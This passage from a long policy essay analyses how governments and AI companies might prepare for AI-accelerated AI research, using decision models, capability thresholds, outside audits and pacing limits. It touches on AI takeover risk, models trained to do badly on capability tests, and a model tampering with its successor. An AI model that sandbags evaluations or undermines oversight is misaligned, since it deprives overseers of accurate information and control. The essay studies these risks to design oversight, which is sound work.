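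The last point depends on how countries value resources. A guaranteed 20% share is worth the same on average as a 20% chance of everything, so a country prefers the guarantee only if it values the remaining 80% at much less than four times the first 20%. That is plausible if superintelligence creates enormous wealth. But a country that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning will demand a much larger share, so the opportunity for a deal could disappear well before anyone wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also concede that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

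Even the problems left to AI need some early work. Many American and British civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the best public models, and officials often choose advisers for loyalty. A government could therefore have excellent AI advice available and still not use it. Changing procurement rules and training staff now would let AI help sooner.

The main objection is that nobody has shown that people can align or control superintelligence. One critic argued this in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and wanted a global moratorium, which would make much of the other preparation unnecessary.

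Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who thinks the chance of takeover is 60% with someone who thinks it is 1%. If they agree about everything else, the first person considers work on preventing takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But the first considers other preparation about 0.4 times as important as the second does, because it matters only if there is no takeover, and the first puts the chance of that at 40% instead of 99%.

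This is a good answer to the claim that other preparation is worthless, but it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget. The relative value of the two kinds of work differs about 150-fold between these people's views (60 divided by 0.4). Someone with the critic's views could reasonably spend nearly everything on preventing takeover and still accept that other work has some value.

### The choice in numbers

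Suppose acting now costs c and removes a share a of a possible harm H. The danger appears with probability p. A government that waits pays c only if the danger appears, and its late action comes in time with probability q. The expected costs are:

- Acting now: c + p · (1 − a) · H
- Waiting: p · c + p · (1 − q · a) · H

Acting now is better if:

c · (1 − p) < p · a · H · (1 − q)

The left side is the expected waste from acting against a danger that never appears, and the right side is the expected extra harm from acting too late.

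With p = 0.1, a = 0.5, H = 100 and c = 2, acting now has an expected cost of 7, and waiting has an expected cost of 10.2 − 5q. Acting now is therefore better when q is below 0.64.

Faster AI progress matters mainly because it lowers q. Suppose that at today's pace an average of 48 months would pass between the first clear evidence of a danger and the harm, while a government needs 12 months to respond. If warning times vary in the way that waiting times for random events do (an exponential distribution) and shrink in proportion to the pace multiple k, then:

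q = e^(−12k/48)

| Pace multiple | Chance that late action comes in time | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 6.3 | Wait |
| 2 | 61% | 7.2 | Act now |
| 4 | 37% | 8.4 | Act now |
| 10 | 8% | 9.8 | Act now |

In this example, doubling the pace is enough to make acting now better than waiting, even though the danger is no more likely or harmful. Cutting the response time from 12 months to 6 would make waiting better again. But acceleration doesn't justify early rules against every imaginable danger. Even if late action always failed, acting now would be worthwhile in this example only if the danger had at least about a 4% chance of appearing.

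A government can also pay to make late action more likely to succeed. Suppose it spends 0.3 on staff, draft rules and rehearsals, which raises q from 0.4 to 0.8. The expected cost of waiting, including the cost of preparation, falls from 8.2 to 6.5, which is less than the cost of acting now.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that an early measure works as well as a late one, but early measures are based on less knowledge, and technical rules can become outdated. If the early measure removes only 30% of the harm and the late one still removes 50%, acting now is better only when q is below 0.24. Acceleration can therefore either strengthen or weaken the case for an early rule.

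It also assumes that c is the full cost of the early rule. But a mistaken rule may be hard to repeal because firms have adapted to it or an agency depends on it. A 20% chance of permanent damage worth 20 adds 4 to the early rule's expected cost. Acting now then costs 11, while waiting costs at most 10.2 even if late action always fails.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows p. If p is 2%, acting now is never worthwhile with the original numbers. If it is 30%, acting now is worthwhile unless late action has more than a 90% chance of succeeding. Experts disagree by at least this much about many AI dangers, so an exact answer would mostly reflect whose estimate the planner chose.

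### Testing options without agreed probabilities

Planners face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that connects actions to results. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), planning around a forecast then tends to fail, because people who disagree about the forecast may never agree on a plan, or may adopt one that fails when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

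Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed an alternative called robust decision making, which they described in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It looks for options that do acceptably well in many different futures:

1. Agree on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. Use a computer to test every option in hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, without first deciding how likely each is.
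3. Find the conditions in which each option does badly.
4. Compare what each option gains and gives up, and judge whether the bad conditions are plausible enough to matter.
5. Redesign the options to remove their weaknesses, then test them again.

Here is a small example using the numbers above. Suppose the danger has either a 2% or a 30% chance of appearing. If progress is slow, late action succeeds 90% of the time without preparation and 95% with it. If progress is fast, those rates are 40% and 80%. The table gives the expected loss for each option.

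| Future | Act now | Wait | Prepare, then act if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% danger, slow progress | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2% danger, fast progress | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30% danger, slow progress | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| 30% danger, fast progress | 17.0 | 24.6 | 18.9 |

Waiting without preparation can lead to a loss 7.6 greater than the best option's, which makes it the riskiest choice. For acting now and for preparing, the difference is at most 1.9, so the choice between them depends on lock-in. If lock-in adds 4 to the early rule's expected loss, preparing is best or nearly best in all four futures. If officials can easily repeal the rule, acting now is equally defensible, and it is better for anyone who mainly fears a future where danger is likely and progress is fast.

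A full study is far more detailed and can take months or years, because analysts have to build the model and consult the people who will use it. That pace works better for planning reservoirs than for AI, where analysts would have to build the model in advance and rerun it with each new generation of systems. They should also test each option under several growth models, including steady, accelerating and slowing progress. Changing the numbers within a single model wouldn't be enough, because the form of the model is in dispute. They should treat response time as uncertain too.

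### Planning a sequence of actions

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways (2013), and demonstrated it with water management in the Dutch Rhine delta. A planner using it chooses a sequence of measures and decides in advance when to move from one to the next:

1. State the goals and what would count as failing to meet them.
2. List possible actions.
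3. Find each action's "sell-by date", the point at which it stops meeting the goals. For a dike, this might be a certain rise in sea level.
4. Map which actions can follow which, and which would rule out others.
5. Choose a preferred pathway, starting with actions that keep good alternatives open.
6. Choose signposts to monitor and trigger values that call for a change.
7. Carry out the first actions, watch the signposts, and change course when a trigger value appears.

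This approach suits AI in one important respect, because the planner needs to know what would make a rule inadequate but not exactly when that will happen. But several of its steps assume that conditions change slowly.

A rule's sell-by date should be a level of capability, which the planner can convert into calendar dates using several growth models. Suppose a rule works until AI systems reach a time horizon of one work-month. In the earlier worked example, they reached it in 24 months with seven-month doublings and 13.5 months with four-month doublings. If the replacement rule takes 18 months, as Illinois's audits do, officials have six months to spare with seven-month doublings, but with four-month doublings they would have had to begin 4.5 months before the forecast's starting date.

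AI planners also have to change course more quickly than a water authority, which can often watch the sea rise for years before building a higher dike. They would have to draft, fund and authorise the next measure before its trigger appears, and probably the one after that as well, because a large jump in capability could make the first of these useless immediately. They also need a holding action, such as a temporary order that lasts until the next measure is ready. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related recommendation that policymakers have the resources to act early and then scale up their response.

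Monitoring is also harder for AI than for the sea. Anyone with a gauge can measure sea level, but AI developers hold most of the evidence about their unreleased systems, and they might try to stay just below a trigger value. The rest of the plan can't work without reporting rules and independent measurement, so these have to come first.

Finally, the method works best when one authority can carry out the whole plan, but responding to an AI emergency would involve developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and several governments. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each would file its intended response to a set of scenarios, so that an authority could find gaps and conflicts beforehand. Institutions in nuclear safety and public health learned to coordinate over decades of practice. Mengesha argues that this kind of learning may be impossible or too dangerous for AI, because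 failures could be more severe and leave less time to respond. A registry would help only if participants filed honest plans, so Mengesha also proposes financial penalties for failing to act as promised.

### The case against early rules

Early rules can be badly wrong because legislators don't yet know what they are regulating. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk with a red flag in front of self-propelled road vehicles. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but versions of the restrictions still applied when lighter motor cars arrived, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. An AI rule that lasted thirty years after its assumptions failed could do much more damage.

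Early rules can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million, but only 0.01% for one that brings in $50 billion. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem after the EU began to enforce its data protection law in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week, and were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

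Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed powers could let a government deliberately favour one company by slowing research at all the others. They also count delays to progress, including medical advances, as a real downside of intervention.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Illinois does by regulating only the largest. This reduces the burden on new companies, though one that outgrows the exemption will still face established rivals with experienced compliance departments. Waiting to regulate also risks entrenchment, since a company that gains a large lead may later have the money and influence to shape the rules. By then, the dependence that Collingridge described would also make the company harder to regulate.

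Waiting can also produce worse rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects a serious incident to create strong public pressure for action, which could lead to measures as crude as a ban on AI data centres. A rule written in a panic could do more harm and less good than one prepared calmly in advance.

The case against early rules is strongest for licences and detailed technical requirements, which require knowledge that nobody has and favour large companies. It is much weaker for reporting duties, expert staff and rehearsals. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends treating all new rules as provisional and giving institutions the authority to adapt them. An expiry date is one way to make a rule provisional, but companies may try to wait it out, and the rule could lapse just when it is most needed.

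### Sorting the current proposals

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities: seeing how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. They argue that governments must prepare plans now and put those plans into effect as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. The table sorts their main suggestions by what a government can do now and what it can leave for later.

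| Priority | Do now | Hold until evidence justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing automation | Require standard reports and fund independent measurement | Have outsiders supervise a company's research or test its systems before internal use |
| Steering and constraining | Draft safety requirements, run war games, develop ways to verify agreements | Limit research or pause specific work in data centres |
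| Adapting | Write emergency plans, strengthen defences against pandemics, help courts and citizens use AI to detect abuses | Carry out the emergency plans |

Outside supervision could reasonably move to the first column. Chan and colleagues compare it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors are based at power plants, and to federal bank supervision. Auditors need time to learn how a company works, so a government that waits for an emergency to bring them in will get little use from them. The safeguards in the last row also need an early start because, as Chan and colleagues note, legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

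As with emergency powers, a government could misuse a power held in reserve, so legislators should decide in advance who may activate it and on what evidence.

IFP takes a similar approach with its list of 23 measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of deliberately limiting AI progress outweigh the harms. They therefore look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the feared risks proved unlikely. Each measure should also:

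- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI as far as possible;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

Many of the recommendations do well on the four questions. Better defences against hackers and pandemics would be useful even without any acceleration. Research on verification could take years, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. If the research succeeded, countries would have tools to check that rivals were keeping to narrow limits on AI research. A government that put off this work until it needed an agreement on such limits would have to make one without these tools.

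Other recommendations are low-regret only for someone who already believes that an American lead makes the world safer. IFP wants tighter American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to preserve the country's lead and gain time to manage the risks. The controls might do this, but they could also encourage China to build up its own industry and make it less willing to cooperate. An American government couldn't reverse either effect by lifting the controls. IFP also wants more electricity and data centres in the United States. These would bring economic benefits in ordinary times, but they could speed up the research that worries IFP.

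The two programmes also differ on disclosure. IFP wants companies to publish much more about how far they have automated their research and how quickly their models are improving, but would legally require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the intended behaviour of models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the extent of automation and the pace of progress to officials and auditors. The fourth question is a reason to prefer a requirement, because a company that publishes these figures today may stop when its lead becomes valuable, which is when outsiders will need them most. Keeping the reports confidential would address much of the commercial objection, and a legislature could easily repeal the requirement if the reports proved useless.

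## Setting thresholds that leave time to act

A government or company that holds a costly measure in reserve has to decide what evidence would justify using it. People agree on this more easily before the evidence arrives, because afterward those who would lose money or a competitive lead by acting have a strong reason to dispute it.

An if-then commitment settles the question in advance. If a measurement reaches a stated level, somebody takes a stated action. Such a commitment has four parts:

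- The indicator is what people measure, such as the pace multiple or a model's success at hacking tasks.
- The level is the value at which the action becomes due.
- The judge decides whether the indicator has reached the level.
- The action is what follows, such as tighter security or a pause in training.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra had all four. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had run more tests and declared in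 *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level, which made stronger safeguards compulsory. The weak point was that OpenAI was judging its own model.

### Counting back from the danger

To place the level, a planner starts from the danger and subtracts the time that people need. Suppose institutions could not cope with AI progress at ten times the present rate, and the pace would get there in 18 months. Under the accelerating model, in which the time taken to reach k times the present pace is proportional to 1 − 1/k, this gives:

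t = 20 · (1 − 1/k) months

The pace reaches twice the present rate after 10 months, which leaves 8 months to act. An assessment as long as METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic would take about a third of that time.

| Level (multiple of the present pace) | Reached after | Time left before tenfold | Time left after an 11-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 months | 11.3 months | 8.8 months |
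| 2 | 10 months | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| 3 | 13.3 months | 4.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 16 months | 2 months | None |

A planner can also work the other way. If assessment, decision and implementation together take T months, the highest level that leaves enough time is:

k = 1 / (0.1 + T/20)

A response time of 12 months requires a level of about 1.4. With 18 months, the delay before Illinois's audits begin, the formula gives 1, so the response would have to start today.

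The model assumes that AI already does all the research, but people still do part of it. The pace could therefore rise more slowly at first and then jump when AI takes over the last human tasks. The time left to act also depends on the shape of the curve. If the pace grew by a constant percentage each month and still reached tenfold after 18 months, it would double after 5.4 months, leaving 12.6 months before it reached tenfold. A planner who can't tell which curve applies should plan for the shorter interval.

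Late measurements further shorten the time left to act. In the prospectus for its share offering, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*, Anthropic admits that much of its evidence on acceleration comes from "lagging indicators". If the indicator in the example runs three months behind, the true pace is already 2.9 times today's when the indicator shows a doubling. After an eleven-week assessment, the pace is about 4.5 times today's, and two and a half months are left.

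### False alarms and late alarms

A lower threshold gives more warning but causes more false alarms, because the indicator is imprecise. If later estimates have about the same relative error as METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic (interval 1.5 to 2.8), the chance that a single estimate sets off the alarm is roughly as follows.

| True pace multiple | Alarm set at 1.5 | Alarm set at 2 |
|---|---|---|
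| 1.2 | 8% | Under 1% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% |
| 2.5 | Over 99% | 92% |

If the alarm is set at a measured speedup of 2, a company whose research has doubled in speed has an even chance of going unnoticed. Setting it at 1.5 nearly always catches the doubling, but sometimes stops work at a company that has barely accelerated.

The burden of proof matters as much as the number. OpenAI acted on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. If the threshold were a doubled pace, a company following that rule would act once the upper end of the interval passed 2, at an estimate of about 1.5. A company that waited for proof would act only when the lower end passed 2, at an estimate of about 2.7. In the worked example, these points are more than six months apart, although both companies could say their threshold was a doubling.

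The right balance between acting needlessly and acting late depends on how much harm each would do. If a needless action does harm C and a late one does harm L, acting is worthwhile once the probability that it is needed exceeds C/(C + L). If a late response would do nine times as much harm as a needless one, the threshold is 10%. Actions that would do little harm if they proved needless should therefore come early. A company might call in outside assessors at 1.5, tighten security at 2 and keep new models out of research at 3. Taking disruptive actions at a low level also makes later ones harder, because staff who have sat through two needless pauses will resist the third.

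### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The best-documented threshold for AI research automation is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects its overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
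2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes that by the time Anthropic reaches this point, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

The words "expects" and "plausibly" in this summary make an early alarm more likely, because Anthropic need not wait for a complete measurement or proof of the cause. "Sustained" and "much" are more open to dispute. For example, someone who thinks AI already contributed much in early 2025 would leave that period out of the baseline, which would change the multiple.

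METR had found fault with Anthropic's evidence before the question became urgent. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected that conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make and still found the conclusion poorly supported.

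In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

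METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low.

Part of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. In August Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, but in Cotra's summary the threshold is set relative to a past rate. If the pace has doubled but would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, as METR's October estimates imply, AI has made the company only about 1.7 times as fast. Such a company could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed and still meet the first condition.

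Cotra concludes from METR's November assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its prospectus early that same week that it "may imminently meet" the definition. This was less than three months after the August report.

The published estimates had also been rising. thezvi notes that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR estimated 1.9. Some of the rise came from adding newer internal models to the calculation, which can also make a threshold appear to approach suddenly.

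METR published its outside check of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. In the worked example, a delay that long would use up almost half of the eight months between a doubled pace and a tenfold one.

### What Anthropic has done since

On 5 November, in the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy. He also promised new steps on safety and security.

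Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes several measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

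These measures overlap with those required at the threshold, but Amodei presented them as steps Anthropic had taken on its own, so it is hard to tell whether the commitment worked or the company would have delayed training anyway. A short public notice would remove the doubt if it gave the company's decision on whether the threshold was met, the date of that decision, the estimate it used and the actions that followed.

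Anthropic has also adopted a simpler if-then rule. If a newly trained model advances the frontier, nobody may use it for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. This rule is much easier to apply than one about the causes of an acceleration, because a company knows when it has finished training a model. But METR needed 77 days for its assessment, more than five times as long. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

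### OpenAI's self-improvement levels

OpenAI has treated self-improvement as a separate danger since its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

The April 2025 version of the framework defines two levels. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to meet a stricter standard of security. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and there are two ways to show this:

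- The model works as a superhuman research scientist.
- The model produces a whole generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a stronger action than any Rodriguez describes at Anthropic, but OpenAI's speed test is met much later. In the worked example, a doubling leaves eight months before the pace reaches tenfold and a fivefold pace leaves two, both measured from the same starting pace. The fivefold pace must also last several months, so the pace would reach tenfold before anyone could confirm that the test had been met. OpenAI's framework therefore depends heavily on its other test, which requires somebody to recognise a superhuman researcher in time.

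High is weak in a different way, because two honest judges could disagree about whether a system meets it. For example, an assistant that speeds up coding enormously but has poor judgement is hard to compare with a human engineer. The pace multiple is at least a number, although judges can dispute its baseline.

According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI classed a model as High for self-improvement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company isolates models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release. A company can have these safeguards whether or not a model has reached High, so they don't show how the model was classified. For Astra's hacking ability, by contrast, OpenAI announced the classification, explained what it meant and listed the safeguards that followed. A planner should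 wait for a similar announcement about self-improvement before relying on the report.

### Whether people still understand the research

In a survey of 25 people by Field, Douglas and Krueger, one AI researcher said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. A threshold on speed has this problem, because a company might double its pace while its staff follow every step, or lose track of its own research without speeding up.

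*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes measuring human understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change in how a company trains its models. They question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people may not use AI during the meeting.

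The people questioned need to thoroughly understand the contribution's design, how it behaves and the process that produced it, and to know the findings well. They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody in the group understands each important part.

If the group gets a failing grade, it must stop developing that contribution and hold back any release that depends on it until it has made up the deficit. Contributors can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and must withdraw affected releases and adopt extra safeguards.

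There is some evidence that understanding is declining. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, with no significant average gain in efficiency. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has also written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they rely on samples. If people fail to understand 10% of contributions, an audit of 20 randomly chosen ones has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 1%, the chance is 18%. Such audits can detect a general decline in understanding, but they will usually miss a single dangerous change.

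Contributors could have AI coach them before an audit, but anyone coached well enough to answer hard questions would understand the work. A more serious objection is that strict audits would hold AI research to the pace at which people can study it. That is the purpose of the audits for someone who fears losing control, but it gives a company whose rivals don't conduct them a strong reason to refuse or to make the questions easy.

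A team could explain every part of a training method and still produce a model with dangerous abilities, so audits can supplement a capability threshold but can't replace it.

Another approach is to base the threshold on who or what carries out the research. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The line could depend, for example, on whether an AI system can start a training run without a person's approval. An inspector could check such permissions far more quickly than METR could measure a change of pace. But a company can keep the approval step and let people approve what they haven't read, a failure that comprehension audits would expose.

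### How thresholds fail

Some commitments are too vague to apply. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify what to measure, what level counts as safe, or who decides. A company can test a draft threshold by giving two teams the same past data and asking each when the company crossed it. If their answers are six months apart, the wording needs more work.

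Even clear wording does little good if the company judges itself. METR's reviews help, but their terms have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. The METR team that published sixteen days later could at least disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

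Anthropic made its plainest admission about the threshold in a prospectus, where American securities law makes a company liable for leaving out important facts. This is only one case, but it suggests that a legal duty to disclose can lead companies to admit things that voluntary reporting does not. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that company frameworks may have to become compulsory standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

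A public judge brings its own risks. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure and that Amodei does not consider how to keep its officials in line. A legislature could reduce this risk by dividing the work among independent assessors who publish the measurement, an agency that decides on the action and a court that can quickly review the decision.

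Companies can also move the level as they approach it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released its first model under the third level before it had fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and later said that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing.

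A company can revise its safety rules without weakening them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its framework after Astra neared the Critical level, but the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so the revision hardly spares the company a burden. A rule that forbade all changes would have prevented this revision too. A better rule would let a company tighten a threshold at any time but require outside approval and a delay of several months before it could loosen one.

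The last failure is a threshold that nobody has to act on. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not pace its development alone. Anthropic then postponed a training run by six weeks, so it is willing to make some sacrifice, but outsiders can't plan around a voluntary delay. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on automation, but *Comprehension Audits* points out that neither company has proposed a value at which those figures would limit anything.

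An action is more dependable if it takes effect without a further decision. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, says staff can't proceed with a training run until it meets the company's new requirements, however long that takes. Under such a rule, the people who want to continue have to show that the safeguards are in place, and they bear the burden of delay rather than the people who are worried.

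## Slowing AI development to keep oversight possible

Crossing a threshold needs to trigger an action, and the most disruptive one is to slow AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The term covers several quite different policies. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he prefers pacing to a pause.

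| Limit on | Who can check it | How a company could get around it | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for capability research | Auditors inside the company | Have a customer generate training data and buy it back | Progress perhaps three to six times slower at first |
| Which models may do AI research | Auditors who read records of what AI agents did | Keep changing an old model and still call it old | At most the length of the wait, once per generation |
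| Capability or estimated risk | Testers with access to unreleased models | Train models to do badly on the tests | As long as the cap holds |
| Resources in risky research | Anyone with the company's staffing and compute records | Relabel capability research as safety research | Depends on how much moves |
| All frontier training, once a condition is met | Auditors at home, inspectors and chip monitoring abroad | Dispute the condition, or train in a secret data centre | Weeks for one company, possibly decades under a treaty |

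### Limiting research compute

The most detailed American proposals are in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would find this limit easier to bear than a ban because it would keep earning money.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much work is both. The proposal therefore requires the company to publish, with a few exceptions, the code and results produced with its safety share of compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But researchers may avoid testing safety methods on secret production code, which could make their work less relevant. The group would start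 with a 5% safety share and raise it once the arrangement worked.

A company could also cheat with the customers' share by paying an outside firm to generate training data or by training on records of customers' use. The proposal bans both and relies on whistleblowers and auditors with extensive internal access to catch violations.

This might slow progress by a factor of roughly three to six. Suppose a company now spends 60% of its compute on capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would incidentally produce about as much capability progress as another 5% of compute, so the effective share would fall to 10%, a sixth of what it was. A year's progress would then take six years if research slows in proportion, or a little over three if compute has only two thirds of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate.

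This effect weakens as the company buys more chips. If its total compute triples in a year, 10% of the new total is half the compute it used for capability research before the limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the share or cap the absolute amount.

Raising the customers' share to 100% turns the rule into a pause. The group regards this as a stopgap, partly because a company could prepare training data in advance and people would keep making models cheaper to run.

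### Making new models wait

Another of the group's options would make companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day rule and the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei wants from Congress are shorter versions of the same idea. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend the wait.

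If a company produces a new generation of models every G days, and each model has to wait W days before working on the next, the time between generations grows from G days to at most G + W days.

| Wait | Effect on a 120-day cycle | Effect on a 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 60 days | 1.5 times as long | 3 times as long |
| 90 days | 1.75 times as long | 4 times as long |
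| 9 months | 3.25 times as long | 10 times as long |

These are upper limits, because the company can keep doing research with its older models in the meantime. A fixed wait slows development only a little at today's pace, but it would slow it a great deal if generations became very short, as they would have to in Ord's runaway case. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt a rapid acceleration will therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow development very little.

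The wait would also let the public use a model before the company uses it for research, whereas companies now use their models for research first. It would also delay any opportunity for a model to tamper with its successor.

Defining the terms is the hard part. A reader of the AI Futures Project article points out that it is difficult to say when training ends, because companies keep improving models after the main training run. A model could therefore count as nine months old even after heavy modification. Auditors would also have to decide whether an agent that fixes a bug in shared training software is doing AI research. The same reader also worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

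### Capping capability or risk

A regulator could instead limit how fast a company's best internal model improves on a capabilities index. The company might then train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the same tasks and having AI systems search the company's records.

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a different measure for pacing AI development, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It also published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved and asked other companies to do the same. The figures describe the initial training, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still improve its models considerably through later reinforcement learning.

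The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's monthly chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, three companies each average about a 1% chance per month. If their risks are independent, the combined chance over 17 months is about 40%, which matches the total the group thinks is achievable while staying ahead of China. The example assumes a 75% chance without restraint.

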